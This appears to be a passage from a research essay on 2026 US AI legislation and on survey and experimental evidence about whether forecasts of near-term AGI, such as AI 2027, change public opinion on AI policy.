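The White House had also changed its approach. Hashim and colleagues write that Schiff's licensing system would in effect put the administration's current practice into law. The SI Force, a White House body, had given leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Sixteen months earlier, a White House adviser had called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction.

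The sponsors have said little about dates when giving their reasons in public. Obernolte and Franklin spoke of fast progress, catastrophic risk and clear rules for business, and Trahan has since argued that Democrats can't wait until 2028 to provide the safeguards voters want. Moran, who had asked about automated research at the 2025 hearing, now tells fellow Republicans that safeguards would help them win in 2028. A politician can hold all these views without having read or believed a forecast.

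The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the forecasts in substance. It would let the government's AI testing centre limit inputs such as compute, set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the centre ban fully automated AI research, the step that leads to an intelligence explosion in *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness*. The bill's wording doesn't show whether the drafters took the idea from those works, from AI companies' own reports of automated research or from METR's findings at Anthropic.

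Most of the bill's measures would take effect too late for the earliest forecasts. They would start 18 months after the president signed it, so even a signing on January 1, 2027 would delay them until July 2028. The AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. If that forecast is right, the government would at first have to rely on the commerce secretary's authority to issue emergency orders to halt, the one major power it would get almost immediately.

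## Whether shorter timelines change public opinion

The sponsors of the 2026 bills rarely mentioned dates in public, and the most direct experiment on the subject suggests that mentioning them would have gained little support. In that experiment, Americans who read that AI could replace workers in many professions within two years were no more supportive of government action than those who read that it would take 36 years.

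### An experiment with three dates

In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang divided 2,440 American adults at random into four groups. Three groups read a short text in which experts predicted that machine learning and robotics could replace people in a wide range of jobs, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. The text dated this "transformative AI" to 2026 for one group, 2030 for another and 2060 for the third. The control group read no timeline. All participants then estimated when machines would take over their own job and other people's, rated how worried they were about job loss, and said whether they supported policies such as a universal basic income, limits on automation and money for retraining.

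The abstract of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that earlier predicted dates generally raised neither worry nor support for any of these policies. Taken together, the three groups that read a prediction worried somewhat more about technological unemployment than the control group, but they wanted the same policies. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that only the 2060 date significantly raised worry by itself.

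These results make a large effect unlikely, but a small one could have gone undetected. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people, and the difference between two groups' percentages had a margin of error of up to 5.6 points. Menon and Zhang would probably have missed a three-point rise in support for retraining.

The 2060 result is odd because a 40-year-old in 2024 will be 76 by then, so the prediction should have been the least threatening to anyone thinking about their own job. Menon and Zhang suggest that people found it more credible than a claim of imminent disruption. The result may also be a fluke, since three comparisons at the usual significance level carry up to a 14% risk of at least one false positive. A significant result for 2060 and an insignificant one for 2026 also don't establish that the two dates had different effects.

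The design drew on construal level theory. According to *Psychological Distance and Mental Abstraction*, the theory holds that people think more abstractly about things that seem unlikely or far away, including in time. Campaigners often go further and assume that people will demand action once a danger feels close. Earlier research on other risks gave reasons to doubt this, and Menon and Zhang's results add to them.

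One explanation is that participants didn't believe the early dates. The texts hardly changed their estimates of when job losses would happen, so the experiment may show only that a few paragraphs can't persuade people that AI is close. It doesn't show what participants would want if they were convinced. Their scepticism about 2026 has proved correct, at least for nurses and teachers.

Menon and Zhang also call beliefs about automation "stubborn". The choice of policies may have made them look more stubborn than they are, because many people's opinions about universal basic income have little to do with AI. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of local elected officials from 2022 and 2023, in which majorities supported regulating AI but 58% opposed a universal basic income.

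The experiment used one short text, about jobs rather than catastrophe, sixteen months after ChatGPT's release. People usually encounter popular forecasts differently, perhaps several times over some months and from someone they trust.

### Texts about harm

People do change their opinions on AI policy when they read about harm. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment conducted in autumn 2024 with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Each participant read one of three invented statements by a politician, except for a control group that read none. The optimistic statement promised higher productivity and new jobs, the pessimistic one warned of fewer jobs and worse conditions, and the balanced one combined the two. The table gives the differences from the control group in percentage points.

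| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Mention job losses as a concern | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 64% | | 45% |
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No significant change |

Most of the extra concern about jobs came from people who had started out optimistic. But the pessimistic statement did not make participants more willing to act. About 43% of all participants said they would sign one of three petitions on Change.org, but only around 3% did. When Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, the differences in policy views had disappeared.

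Information can also calm people. In *The End of Work Feels Near*, Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) gave Americans and Germans scientific findings on how automation was likely to affect the labour market. Participants became less concerned, though their response depended on what they already believed.

One experiment tested a popular forecast on AI experts rather than the public. Field (2025) asked them to rate nine statements about AI risk, read a short passage and rate the statements again (*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*). The passage came from Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, Bill Joy's *Wired* essay, a piece by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, or an ordinary news story that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Concern rose slightly, but the change was not statistically significant, and experts responded to Aschenbrenner's dramatic story much as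 they did to the news story. Only 87 of the 111 participants continued past the reading, about 22 for each passage, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

The experts' written objections are more informative than the averages. One thought that counting orders of magnitude "smells strongly" of Kurzweil's reasoning about transistors and neurons. Another complained of writers who "extrapolate naively from a graph". Before reading anything, 42% of the experts agreed that AGI was too far away to worry about, and only 27% thought existing methods could produce it. A steeper trend line won't persuade someone who rejects the inference from computation to ability.

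No published experiment appears to have tested how *AI 2027* affects public opinion, or to have varied the predicted date of a catastrophe instead of the predicted date of job losses.

### When people expect advanced AI

A forecast of AGI by 2027 sounds early only to people who expect AGI later, and many people don't expect it at all. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) reports a June to October 2024 survey of 1,026 Swedes, a quarter of the random sample invited. The table gives the percentage who expected each development in each period.

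| Development | Within 5 years | 6–10 years | 11–20 years | Over 20 years | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major medical breakthroughs | 22 | 35 | 21 | 4 | 17 |
| Major increase in unemployment | 9 | 19 | 11 | 2 | 59 |
| AI does all jobs as well as humans | 5 | 8 | 10 | 5 | 72 |
| Superintelligence beyond human control | 3 | 6 | 14 | 11 | 66 |

Swedes were twice as likely to expect mass unemployment within ten years as to expect AI that could do every job. People can therefore worry about work without expecting AGI, which may be another reason the date of "transformative AI" mattered so little to Menon and Zhang's participants.

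More people expected uncontrollable superintelligence than expected machines that could do all jobs, although a superintelligence should be able to do most of them. Respondents may have been thinking of work they felt only a person could do well, such as caring for someone. The wording probably encouraged scepticism too, as Fors Connolly and colleagues acknowledge, because AI researchers give far later dates when asked about occupations instead of tasks.

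American figures are very different. The Sentience Institute, a non-profit research group, runs a survey series called Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS). *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey* reports that the median respondent in 2023 expected AGI in two years, which would have been 2025, and both human-level AI and superintelligence in five.

Part of the contrast comes from how the medians were calculated. The AIMS medians exclude everyone who answered "never", as *Public Opinion on AI Safety* explains. If the Swedish researchers had done the same, their median for AI that does all jobs would have been 11 to 15 years instead of "never".

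AIMS also left its terms undefined, and respondents put AGI three years before human-level AI, though specialists often use the two terms for nearly the same thing. Many respondents were probably guessing at what the words meant. But in a survey from before ChatGPT, GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* found a gap between the public's dates and AI researchers' that seemed too large for definitions to explain. A 2017 pilot using the researchers' definition gave similar results.

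Expected dates moved earlier around the time of ChatGPT's release. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024), which draws on the AIMS survey waves of 2021 and 2023, calls them "surprisingly short and shortening". ChatGPT appeared between those waves, but so did extensive news coverage and several public warnings, and two surveys can't separate their effects. The third wave finished in December 2024, four months before *AI 2027* came out, so it can't show whether the scenario changed anyone's dates.

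### A turn in April 2025

By the autumn of 2026, most Americans were uneasy about AI. In an AP-NORC poll published in October, 64% said it was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll the month before, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

Unease was already common in 2023, when 49% of AIMS respondents said AI development was too fast and 48% were concerned that AI was likely to cause human extinction. The first figure has probably risen. The second is hard to compare with Quinnipiac's because "could threaten", Quinnipiac's wording, is a much weaker claim than "is likely to cause". Wording matters a lot even within one survey. In AIMS, 71% supported regulation that slows AI development, but 37% opposed it when the question was about opposition instead. Those figures add up to 108%, so some people must have been agreeing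 with whatever the question proposed.

The best evidence on timing comes from *Support for AI Development* (Jones 2024, last updated June 2026). Since April 2024, Jones, a sociologist, has paid eleven Americans a day to rate their support for further AI development from −3 to +3. The paper analyses 8,551 answers. Support averaged 0.99 in the first thirty days, rose for a year, then began falling by about one point a year. It averaged 0.46 in the last thirty days, which ended in May 2026. The estimated turning point is 18 April 2025, fifteen days after the publication of *AI 2027*.

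The coincidence is weak evidence. The estimate has a standard error of 19 days, so the turn could have come at any time from mid-March to late May. In that period METR also published its chart of time horizons, President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, and Douthat's interview with Kokotajlo appeared. Support for AI also kept falling for more than a year, whereas the effect of a text in Battiston and colleagues' experiment disappeared within about two months. One publication could cause such a long decline only if other people kept repeating its message.

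*AI 2027* also had too few readers to change national opinion much directly. If five million American adults had read it, they would have been about 2% of the adult population, so national opinion would have moved by about two points even if all of them had turned against AI. Any larger influence must have come through news reports, videos and politicians, and these also spread many other stories about AI.

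Jones's respondents come from Prolific, a website that recruits paid survey participants. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compared Prolific users with a more representative sample in late 2024 and found that the Prolific users saw less risk in AI. A constant bias of this kind would make support look too high but wouldn't create a false decline. The decline looks smaller over a longer period, because Jones's earlier weekly survey, which used slightly different wording, put support in April 2022 at the equivalent of +0.48, almost exactly the figure for May 2026.

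### Other reasons to worry

Fear for jobs is probably the strongest alternative to forecasts as an explanation of public opinion on AI. In Battiston and colleagues' control group, 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. But 61% expected the same of industrial robots, which are not predicted to become superintelligent, so much of this pessimism is probably an older fear of machines. Poorer people have more reason for this fear. TechRadar's *Most Americans think the pace of AI development is moving too fast* reports that 55% of respondents in households earning $50,000 or less were worried about AI replacing their jobs.

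These fears are also a kind of forecast, since AI has had no large effect on employment so far. Some people may have gotten them from predictions about AGI. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* argues that the real backlash will come only if unemployment rises by about two percentage points and the public clearly blames AI. If so, today's polls measure a fairly mild version of that backlash.

Data centres give people something to complain about now. Jones asked respondents to explain their answers and found that the odds of mentioning water or electricity rose about 6.5-fold a year. In November 2026, voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures, by CNBC's count. Opponents talked about utility bills, water and air pollution, which people can object to without having a view on AGI.

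Harm to children has also been in the news. Character.AI, a companion chatbot company that faced lawsuits over the deaths of young users, declared bankruptcy in October 2026. The same week, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled the public about ChatGPT's safety. These events may have added to the concern in recent polls, but they came too late to explain a turn in April 2025.

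Personal use could push opinion either way. Users of the survey platform Prolific have more experience of AI than other Americans and see less risk in it, but Pauketat and colleagues found that differences in familiarity didn't reliably explain the gap. Jones also found that support was falling faster among younger people, with a yearly decline about 0.37 points steeper for a 25-year-old than for a 65-year-old.

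Party politics explains some of the pattern. Republicans won the presidency and both houses of Congress in November 2024, and since that December they have supported AI development more than Democrats have. But party politics can't explain why majorities in both parties told AP-NORC that AI was moving too fast.

The largest measured change in politicians' views came before both *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027*. Hatz and colleagues found that support for regulating AI among local officials rose from 56% in spring 2022 to 74% in spring 2023, and among Republicans from 43% to 68%. The share who expected AI's long-term effects to be negative rose from 35% to 55%. ChatGPT is the obvious cause, though Hatz and colleagues can't rule out others. Thousands of people, including leading AI researchers, also signed an open letter that spring calling for a six-month pause.

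In a survey of Americans, *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence wave 2*, people who agreed more strongly with one kind of concern about AI also tended to agree with the others, whether the concern was catastrophe or present-day ethics. Asking people which danger worries them most therefore won't settle whether shorter timelines change public opinion.

### How to tell the causes apart

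A better experiment would give one group *AI 2027* as published, a second group the same story moved to the 2040s, and a control group something unrelated. Researchers would need to ask participants when they now expected AGI, to check whether they had believed the date, and survey them again a few months later to see which effects had lasted. Comparing the two versions would isolate the effect of the date, and comparing both with the control group would measure the effect of the story.

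Repeated surveys of the same people would help show what causes worry about AI outside the laboratory. If forecasts cause it, people who hear of one should first expect AGI sooner and then become more worried. If data centres cause it, worry should grow fastest near planned sites, even among people who think AGI will never come. Neither AIMS nor Jones's survey can show these patterns, because each samples new people every time.

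Jones's public data allow an easier test. Nearly 6,000 respondents wrote a few sentences explaining their answers, and Jones counted mentions of water and electricity with a simple text search. The same search for "superintelligence", "extinction" or "2027" would show whether those words became more common in the spring of 2025.
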